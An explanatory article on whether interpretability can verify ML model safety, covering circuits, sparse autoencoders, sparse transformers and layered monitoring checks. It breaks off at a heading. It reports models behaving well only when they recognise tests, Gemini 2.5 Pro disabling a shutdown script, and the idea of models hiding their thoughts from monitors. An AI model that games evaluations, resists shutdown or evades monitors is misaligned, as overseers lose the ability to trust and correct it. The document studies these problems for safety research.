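# Limits of interpretability for verifying machine learning systems

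## What it means to explain a learned model and to verify it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Some of the interest in it comes from scientific curiosity, but much comes from concern about safety. If people could see how a model arrives at its outputs, they might be able to check that it is safe before relying on it. Whether explanations make such a check possible is disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without some background on how these models are made and clear definitions of a few words that specialists use in more than one way, especially "complete" and "verify".

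### How training produces a model

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A learned model is also a program, but its behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train the kind of model behind current chatbots. They link layers of simple computing units, called neurons, through connections of adjustable strength, then run examples through the network. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Over billions or trillions of examples, these adjustments produce a system that can summarise a report or write code.

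When a model learns to summarise reports, nobody states a rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers can copy, inspect and alter every parameter, but several billion numbers are not an explanation of why the model gave one answer rather than another. The model may also have used a method that no person would have tried. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

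### Features, superposition and circuits

When a model processes an input, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. Activations change with the input while the model's parameters stay fixed, so activations are the closest thing there is to a record of the model's computation on a particular input.

The natural first step is to examine neurons one at a time and ask what activates each of them. This sometimes works, but a neuron often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to humans, so researchers have moved to studying patterns that spread over many neurons, which they call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model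 treats it. The simplest such structure is a direction, meaning a fixed proportion in which many neurons are active together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use "feature" for the thing in the input that the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern is the more important sense for explaining a model, because researchers can switch a pattern off.

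The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated inputs is superposition, the idea that a model stores far more features than it has neurons. In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and features stored along them interfere very little if only a few are active at a time. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons that respond to several features can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

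If superposition holds, researchers have to separate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite the first network's activations *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are neurons, and *z* lists how strongly each direction is present. Training penalises both the squared distance between *h* and *Dz* and the total size of the entries in *z*. The second penalty forces most entries to zero, so that a handful of directions describes any one input. People or other models then name each direction by examining the inputs on which it is active. Because *Dz* only approximates *h*, the description omits whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set.

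Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation. To show how the parts work together, researchers draw the whole computation as a graph, with parts of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the portion of that graph that they believe produces a given behaviour. Its nodes may be features or larger components such as attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

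### Explanation as prediction under intervention

A pattern in a model's activations can accompany a behaviour without producing it. For example, a simple classifier can often read a fact off the activations even though the model makes no use of that fact. Mechanistic interpretability requires an explanation to identify what produces the behaviour. Williams and colleagues place it in a tradition of mechanistic explanation familiar from biology, in which an explanation shows how a phenomenon arises from the causal interactions of organised parts and so supports intervention. A causal explanation of a model therefore predicts how changing its internal parts will affect its output.

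How much an explanation must predict is less settled. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on any input is very demanding, whereas a practical goal, such as making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, may require understanding only a small part of the mechanism.

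The standard intervention is ablation, which means switching off or overwriting part of a model to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network come to depend on the average output of earlier ones. They used an average value instead.

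An invented payment-screening model, far smaller than any real one, illustrates the logic. It takes an amount and a payee and outputs either "hold" or "release". After training, it has two internal parts, A and B, which each output 1 when the amount is over 10,000 euros and 0 otherwise. The model holds the payment when A + B is at least 1. A researcher who knows none of this examines A, sees that it is active on large payments, and proposes the explanation that A detects the large amount and its output causes the hold.

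To test this, the researcher collects 200 payments, half of them large. The intact model holds the 100 large ones and releases the rest. When the researcher ablates B so that A works alone, the results are the same for all 200 payments, which fits the explanation. The researcher then restores B and ablates A. If the hold depended on A, the model would now release every payment. It still holds all 100 large ones, because B can also trigger the hold.

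### Faithful and complete

The explanation in terms of A is faithful because it matches a computation the model performs, but it is incomplete because it leaves out something that affects the behaviour in question. Wang and colleagues turned both ideas into measurements, and the payment model is a variant of an example of theirs in which two identical circuits run side by side. Suppose *M* is the whole model, *C* is the proposed circuit, and *F* is a score on the task, here the number of large payments held out of 100. The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. With A as the circuit, the difference is 100 − 100 = 0, a perfect result. The circuit is complete if it and the model still score alike when the same parts are removed from both, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of the circuit's parts. If *K* is all of A, the circuit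 has nothing left and holds no payments, while the model still holds 100, so the difference is 100, the largest possible.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences containing two names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the missing word is "Mary". They identified a few attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and ablated all of them together. The score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. Adding these backup heads brought the proposed circuit to 26 heads, and it achieved 87 per cent of the full model's score. Even then, a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the scores of the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 points, on a task where the intact model scores 3.56. Nobody can rule out such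 sets by testing them all, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) derives a quicker check for completeness: ablating a complete circuit must remove the behaviour, and running it alone must preserve it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also includes components that inhibit performance in a complete circuit. These are easy to miss because a circuit can perform well without them. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, a circuit of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model because the late heads outside it reduced performance on balance. The paper still calls the circuit complete within the layers that carry the mechanism, so the term is not used consistently. Researchers may also be tempted to leave components out because they want circuits small enough to understand, but *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*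 (2025) observes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful.

### Testing, proof and verification

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *verification* generally, as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. Some sources use the term more narrowly. One of the standards listed by the software vendor Squoring equates it with formal proof that a program is correct. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) uses it much more broadly, for a whole regime of formal checks, expert validation, institutional review, monitoring and revocation. The general definition is the most useful for comparing these approaches because it requires evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, without restricting where that evidence comes from.

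Testing provides evidence by running the system on chosen inputs. Suppose the payment model must hold every payment over 10,000 euros, but no one has noticed that B also outputs −1 whenever the payee is one particular account. A large payment to that account gives A + B = 0, and the model releases it. If none of the 200 test payments goes to that account, the model passes every test. If the 100 large payments in the test were a random sample of those in ordinary traffic, 100 successes give 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of large payments in that traffic. This estimate does not cover payments by a thief who knows the account number. Edsger Dijkstra's maxim was that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence, but according to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed that one can try every input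 when the number of inputs is finite.

A formal proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as determining whether a property *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in a specified set *X* of admissible inputs, where *f* is the function the network computes. In practice, the software searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, it returns it; if it proves that none exists, the property is certain for the whole set. For the payment model, the counterexample would be a large payment to the account in question. The software would need only the model's parameters and an exact statement of the requirement, not a human-readable explanation. The exact statement is often harder to supply than the parameters. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which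 means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. Proving local robustness would not show that a model is honest.

Explanation could help where tests are insufficient and nobody can write the property down. Barez and colleagues count verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can confirm only its presence. A researcher who fully understood B would see the −1 without having to guess the account number first. But the explanation in terms of A omits the −1. Even an explanation that included both parts, but described B only as a second detector of large amounts, would correctly predict the result of every possible ablation on the 200 payments. Researchers measure an explanation's completeness only on the inputs they use.

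### What trust rests on

Verification-based trust rests on having checked the system itself. A bank has this trust in its payment model if its engineers have traced A and B. A bank that has run the model for three years without a loss trusts the model's track record, and a bank that installed it because a regulator approved it trusts the regulator. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) draws a similar distinction between intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a model reasons and finding that reasoning acceptable, and extrinsic trust, which comes from the model's behaviour or from expert opinion. Patients trust doctors in both ways, for the studies they cite and for their history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on test results is extrinsic because, although a test examines the system, anyone who relies on the result is trusting that the test cases resemble future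 cases.

The same paper defines warranted trust in a way that applies to incomplete explanations. To trust a model is to expect it to keep to some "contract", a stated expectation about its behaviour. The trust is warranted if a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would, at least in theory, change the trust. For example, the contract might be that the model holds every large payment, and an auditor might trust it to do so because of the explanation in terms of A. If someone added the exception for the thief's account to B, or removed it, the auditor's trust would not change. The trust is therefore unwarranted by this definition, even though the explanation describes A correctly.

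Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. That percentage alone cannot establish how far to trust a verification based on the circuit, because the unexplained variance may be noise or may come from the harmful behaviour that the verification was meant to find.

There are five main responses. Some researchers want to explain the model fully, so that no unexplained part could contain an unseen danger. Others expect parts of the model to remain unexplained and would use partial explanations as one layer of evidence alongside other safeguards. A third group would rely on tests. *Beyond Explainability* (2025), for example, asks that a system's outputs be reliable, consistent and robust whether or not anyone can explain them. A fourth option is to accept the judgment of an institution, an expert or another AI system that did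 the checking. The fifth is to grant authority in stages, allowing a system to do more, with less supervision, only as evidence about it accumulates.

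## The case for explaining models fully

Some researchers think that people can come to understand a learned model completely, and that the safety of very capable models may depend on trying to do so. These researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists. As the interpretability company Goodfire observes in *on optimism for interpretability*, developers have complete access to a model's parameters and activations, so someone who knows how to look can examine any part of the computation. Two essays from 2025 argue for making the attempt, one by the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other by a researcher at OpenAI. The essays have different aims, although they use similar terms.

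### Opacity as the source of the problem

Dario Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of current AI arise because nobody can see how it works. Developers therefore cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They also cannot produce firm evidence of the danger, which Amodei thinks is one reason the debate is so polarised.

The difficulty is clearest with deception. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers, so developers cannot learn much about whether a model is deceptive by questioning it and watching what it does. Amodei compares this method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, pose a related problem because the number of possible jailbreaks is huge and developers learn that one exists only by finding it. Amodei suggests that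 someone who could look inside the model might block jailbreaks systematically and also determine what dangerous knowledge the model has.

He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI to follow a treatment. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, those teams knew there was a fault to find. A team that finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor.

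Amodei acknowledged that the scan was far from working. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3 per cent. He would still "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and he announced a nearer goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He therefore called for more researchers, for rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and for controls on chip exports to China that might give researchers another year or two.

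The date is now close, and Anthropic's reported progress is more modest than the goal. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), interpretability has become an important part of how the company assesses alignment and has provided evidence in all recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models. This regular use does not establish how reliable the methods are, and the update gives no figure for the share of problems they detect. The update also retires Anthropic's broader alignment goal while the company considers which goals would be most effective, and none of the dated goals left in the public roadmap concerns interpretability.

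In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody could stop the progress of AI, only steer it. In September 2026 he published an essay calling for a slower pace. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes this as a real reversal. Ball also points to Amodei's admission that Anthropic still chooses what to include in its model cards and risk reports, even though they run to hundreds of pages. The company makes that choice for interpretability evidence too.

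### Debugging, and fixes that last

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) aims for a full understanding of how neural networks work, which is more than a reliable scan would provide. Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, gives two reasons for preferring this aim to methods that produce useful results sooner.

Gao argues that mechanistic understanding of a model has the same advantage over experiments on its behaviour as a debugger has over print statements. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing a few values as the program runs gets a little information from each attempt, and the picture that builds up may mislead. A debugger pauses the program and displays its internal state, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The advantage is greatest when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when developers want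 to know whether a model shares their aims or is only pretending to (scheming).

The other reason is that today's safety methods need to keep working on future models, and Gao expects very advanced AI to look quite different from current systems. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like software that someone fixed by switching settings until it ran. A developer who knows why a fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

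There is some evidence that understanding carries over in this way. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts replies to critics of the field with the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers discovered them in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and the discovery led to better state space models, which have a different design. The improvement was in performance, and nobody has yet shown a comparable transfer for a safety fix.

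Gao admits that full understanding has no watertight definition, but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. They can test the description of a feature by replacing the real activations with those the description predicts and checking whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, a strict form of intervention. The model must still perform well when researchers swap any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, or set any part it treats as irrelevant to any value that part takes on ordinary training text.

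Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao thinks it is healthy for a field to have demanding metrics it has yet to meet, because they give researchers a direction. He also sees a social drawback, since few people want to publish a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, even if it has passed a harder test. But if everything scores zero, the strict metrics cannot show which approach is closest to succeeding, and an approach that improves on a weak metric may never pass a strict one. The field has at least become more careful. *High level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, written by a self-described sceptic, describes much of the early work as "just-so stories" but notes an improvement.

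### Training a model that people can read

Most work on circuits starts with an ordinary model and tries to untangle it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that were less tangled from the start. Each neuron in an ordinary, "dense" network connects to thousands of others. The team forced most of the weights, which set the strength of each connection, to be exactly zero. A neuron with only a few connections has less opportunity to take part in many features at once.

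The models resemble GPT-2 in design and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also leaves only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point.

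The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model must choose whether to close a string that opened with a double quotation mark with a double or a single one. To find the circuit for a task, the pruning software assigns an adjustable number to every node and freezes the node at its average activation if that number falls below zero. The software searches for the numbers that minimise *L* + *λk*, where *L* is the error on the task, *k* is the number of nodes still working, and *λ* sets how heavily size counts. The usual target was *L* = 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

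This is stricter than the study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues in two ways. The nodes are single neurons and single channels, whereas Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads of 64 channels each. The averages also come from the whole training text. If they came from the task's own examples, the frozen parts would keep whatever those examples have in common, leaving the circuit less to compute.

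At any given level of error, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Performance on the task survived when the team ran a circuit alone, but collapsed when they ablated the circuit and left everything else. Gao compares the result with the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which leaves out a whole class of layers. For behaviour of roughly similar complexity, the sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models to be simple, whereas Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

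### Three circuits explained by hand

A small circuit may still be unintelligible, so the team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, trying to explain what every part did.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses. The team say they are confident in this account.

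The second circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far (the words, symbols and fragments in which a model processes text), and a second head compares the average with a threshold. For illustration, suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model distinguishes them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model misclassifies it as flat.

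The real model fails in this way on long lists. It also fails when a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket comes before a flat list, because the extra bracket raises the average. The team predicted both failures from the circuit and then confirmed them. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper for the debugger argument, because knowing that the model takes an average shows where to look for a fault that a tester might miss after trying thousands of short lists.

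The third circuit tracks whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The team say only that they "believe" the model works this way, and they describe the circuit as partly interpretable.

Even the clearest of these explanations is a simplification, and none of the circuits is fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. For the string circuit, the team treat one signal as a constant. When they fixed it at a constant value across the whole training text, the model's error rose by about a sixth as much as when they removed the signal, so the model uses its variation elsewhere. For the bracket circuit, they set aside 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They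 warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, although they judge it harmless here.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could remove some of this overhead. But chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at collecting scattered ones, and Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable, but making it larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both its ability and its interpretability. So far the team have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still gave that limit when the paper appeared at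 the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The authors do not expect anyone to use this method to build a leading model or to explain one completely. They suggest instead that researchers could make a series of readable models, up to roughly the ability of GPT-3, and look for recurring mechanisms that might also exist in dense models. They also suggest that researchers could train a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, and use it as evidence about the dense model's safety.

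The imitation relies on "bridges", small learned functions that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. In a first trial, the team altered the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into its dense partner, which then became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. A second trial, on code that should end in a colon or a new line, had a weaker effect. Both trials used four-layer models. They show that a signal in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but they are far from showing that the dense model contains nothing else of importance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the programme "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

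### An older argument for readable models

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build readable models for uses such as bail and medicine instead of explaining unreadable ones. She objects to fitting a second, simpler model to an opaque one and presenting it as an explanation. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 per cent, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

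Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A list of a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well. Rudin expects this to be common, because a dataset often permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes not using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

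Explanations of language models are also imperfect. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, only approximates the activations it describes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can reply that they test their explanations by intervening inside the model, which is a stronger check than comparing outputs, but their explanations still don't fully match the model.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to apply to language models. Her evidence comes mainly from tables in which each column already has a meaning, such as a defendant's age. A language model receives text and has to form its own concepts, and no short list of rules can summarise a report. Weight-sparse transformers are the closest we have to a readable language model, and they clearly show the loss of accuracy that Rudin found to be largely a myth. Her advice still applies to the choice of tool. A bank that wants to hold payments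 over 10,000 euros does not need a learned model.

### Hidden structure

A commenter on Gao's essay raised the main objection to the whole programme, starting with the question of what "full understanding" would enable a person to do. If it means being able to answer any question about a model from memory, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail, more than any human mind could hold.

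Suppose instead that the person has to answer only one question at a time and can study the model for as long as necessary. The commenter argues that this helps less than it seems to. To be sure that an answer is exact, the person must show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, such as the exception for one account in the invented payment model. That means examining everything that could affect the answer, which in a large model could be almost any part of it.

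A defender of full understanding might settle for good but inexact arguments. The commenter was once more optimistic about these, but now doubts them because of self-repair, which Wang and colleagues found in the backup heads of GPT-2 small, and because of negative heads, which work against the behaviour under study. The commenter also thinks that settling for such arguments no longer counts as "ambitious". *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article published by AI Frontiers, argues that it may be impossible to describe a terabyte-sized model both in full detail and briefly enough for people to grasp.

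Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the reward is large enough to justify trying. One commenter argues that less ambitious methods all find some internal signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models against it, which rewards models whose bad behaviour no longer produces the signal. Understanding the cause of the behaviour would let developers correct that cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thinks this work could succeed given ten years and perhaps a great deal of help from AI. Another commenter fears that a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts, passing every test while leaving nothing legible to monitor.

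These replies give reasons to want a full explanation, but they do not show how to rule out hidden structure. The sparse models come closer, because their connections are few enough to count. The string circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An auditor checking what else those components do would have to examine the other 32, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that people could understand this circuit without examples of the task. The corresponding total for the bracket circuit is 283 edges, plus another 1,217 for the parts they set aside. They expect this circuit to be difficult to trace without examples. Both circuits come from small models doing simple tasks, and researchers have not yet been able to explain some networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

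The objection is weaker against Amodei, who wants to detect "most" problems and doesn't promise an exact answer to every question. A scan could miss some hidden structure and still meet that standard if it caught enough faults to be useful. But a developer who used it would still need other evidence about the faults it missed.

The commenter who raised the objection likes most of the research that Gao recommends, and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to remain useful for very different future systems. The disagreement is largely about whether an aim that is probably impossible should guide the field. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has decided that it should not, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* favours research that proves useful on specific tasks. A critic, writing in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, expects this decision to displace understanding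 altogether. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than black-box methods. The critic argues that if both are judged on the same measure, only the internal methods that improve it will survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The technique's developers warn that the descriptions could include structure that is not there.

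A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether researchers could instead divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a good explanation for each, even if no single explanation covered them all. They would then not have to understand the entire model at once. They would still have to show that the regions covered every relevant input, and for the payment model, one region would have to include the thief's account.

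## The case for partial explanation as one layer of evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer neural networks. He also believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI. In a May 2025 post, he said he no longer believed this. He still thinks the research is worth funding, because a partial explanation may catch some cases that other checks miss.

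### Why Nanda gave up on high reliability

Like Amodei, Nanda used to argue that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one could fake its answers far more easily than its internal computation. He now thinks that people who argue this way apply a double standard, treating the flaws of behavioural tests as fatal while assuming that internal methods have none as serious.

Nanda thinks interpretability tools miss things, because of superposition and the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders. There is no independent record of what a model computes, so researchers have to judge explanations by indirect measures. Models also seem to combine clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned heuristics. Nanda guesses that deception would be part of the clean structure, but he can't be sure. Showing that a danger is absent is harder than finding one. Most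 of the best results come from small or outdated models, and using AI to extend them to large ones would add errors. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that existing tools cannot read.

More generally, Nanda finds it implausible that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations, and he is just as doubtful about black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. By high reliability he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. His forecast covers only human research, and he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

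If no method is highly reliable, Nanda thinks developers have three options for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They can decline to build it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods first, or accept the risk of deploying it with imperfect safeguards. Partial methods could still do a lot of good with systems built before superintelligence, which are probably easier to check but may still be dangerous. Even for those systems, interpretability is probably not his first choice. He expects quicker gains from reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

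In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda summed up his change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He also gave an example of how an internal result can mislead. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked for directions to the tower, the model described the train journey to Rome. The model would give this answer whether the edit had replaced the stored fact or had left it in place and added a new one strong enough to override it. Later work supported the second explanation, because the edited model answers Rome when someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. Similarly, a developer who believes that dangerous knowledge is gone from a model may have only suppressed it, and anyone with full control of the model could recover it fairly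 easily.

### Choosing the task before the method

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had reorganised its research along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested, but most existing techniques worked poorly on it because it involved large models and long chains of reasoning.

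Under the new method, a project usually starts from a safety goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when they are tested. Nobody can measure progress on models that do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. They ask whether success on the task would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. If it would not, they need another task.

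They then try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, or writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. They may also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept in the activations, or steer the model by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. They try something more complicated only if these fail, and they keep a complicated white-box method, one that reads or changes the model's internals, only if it beats the simple methods on the same task. The team would apply the same test to full reverse-engineering. The rule reflects its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them, then found that simpler tools were often better at detecting a known concept.

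The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers responded. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference as a direction *v* that roughly represents being tested. During the evaluation they replaced the activations *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

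This was good evidence that the score of 0 per cent could not be trusted, but weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 per cent. The change only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, and *v* might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers must check for it. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which direction the researchers choose. The team also concedes that the work was not interpretability in the strict sense, because it used the model's internals to control the model and explained very little, so the example supports access to internals more directly than explanation.

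In another of the team's cases, the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer due to shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it saw a conflict between this request and the instruction to finish the problems. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the project without examining the model's internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

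### What a second check adds

Nanda proposes a portfolio of imperfect checks, and the value of a portfolio depends on how its failures overlap. Suppose that a behavioural test and a white-box check each miss 10 per cent of bad cases, and that either one can raise the alarm. A bad case gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(test misses) × P(white-box check misses, given that the test missed)

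If the errors are independent, the second factor is still 0.1 and the product is 0.01, so 10 of 1,000 bad cases get through. If both checks fail on the same cases, the second factor is 1, so 100 get through and the white-box check adds nothing. If the white-box check misses half of what the test missed, 50 get through.

A less accurate check can therefore be a better second layer than a more accurate one. A second behavioural test might also miss only 10 per cent of bad cases overall, but miss 80 of the 100 that the first test missed, leaving 80 undetected. A white-box check that misses half of all bad cases, independently of the first test, would leave 50. This is why Nanda says interpretability can add value without being more accurate than other methods, as long as its errors are different.

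The way developers combine the checks also matters. Nanda suggests using probes as a cheap first layer and running a more expensive check, such as another model reading the chain of thought, only when a probe fires. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the system catches a bad case only if both checks detect it. If each check independently misses 10 per cent of bad cases, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and misses 19 per cent, which is worse than either check alone. To miss only 1 per cent, developers must run both checks on every case and flag it if either check fires. This increases false alarms. If each check independently flags 5 per cent of harmless cases, the pair flags nearly 10 per cent.

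In theory, three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent would together miss 0.1 per cent, which is about the standard Nanda considers unattainable. Anyone who shares his pessimism must doubt either that the checks are this good or that they fail independently.

### When both checks fail on the same cases

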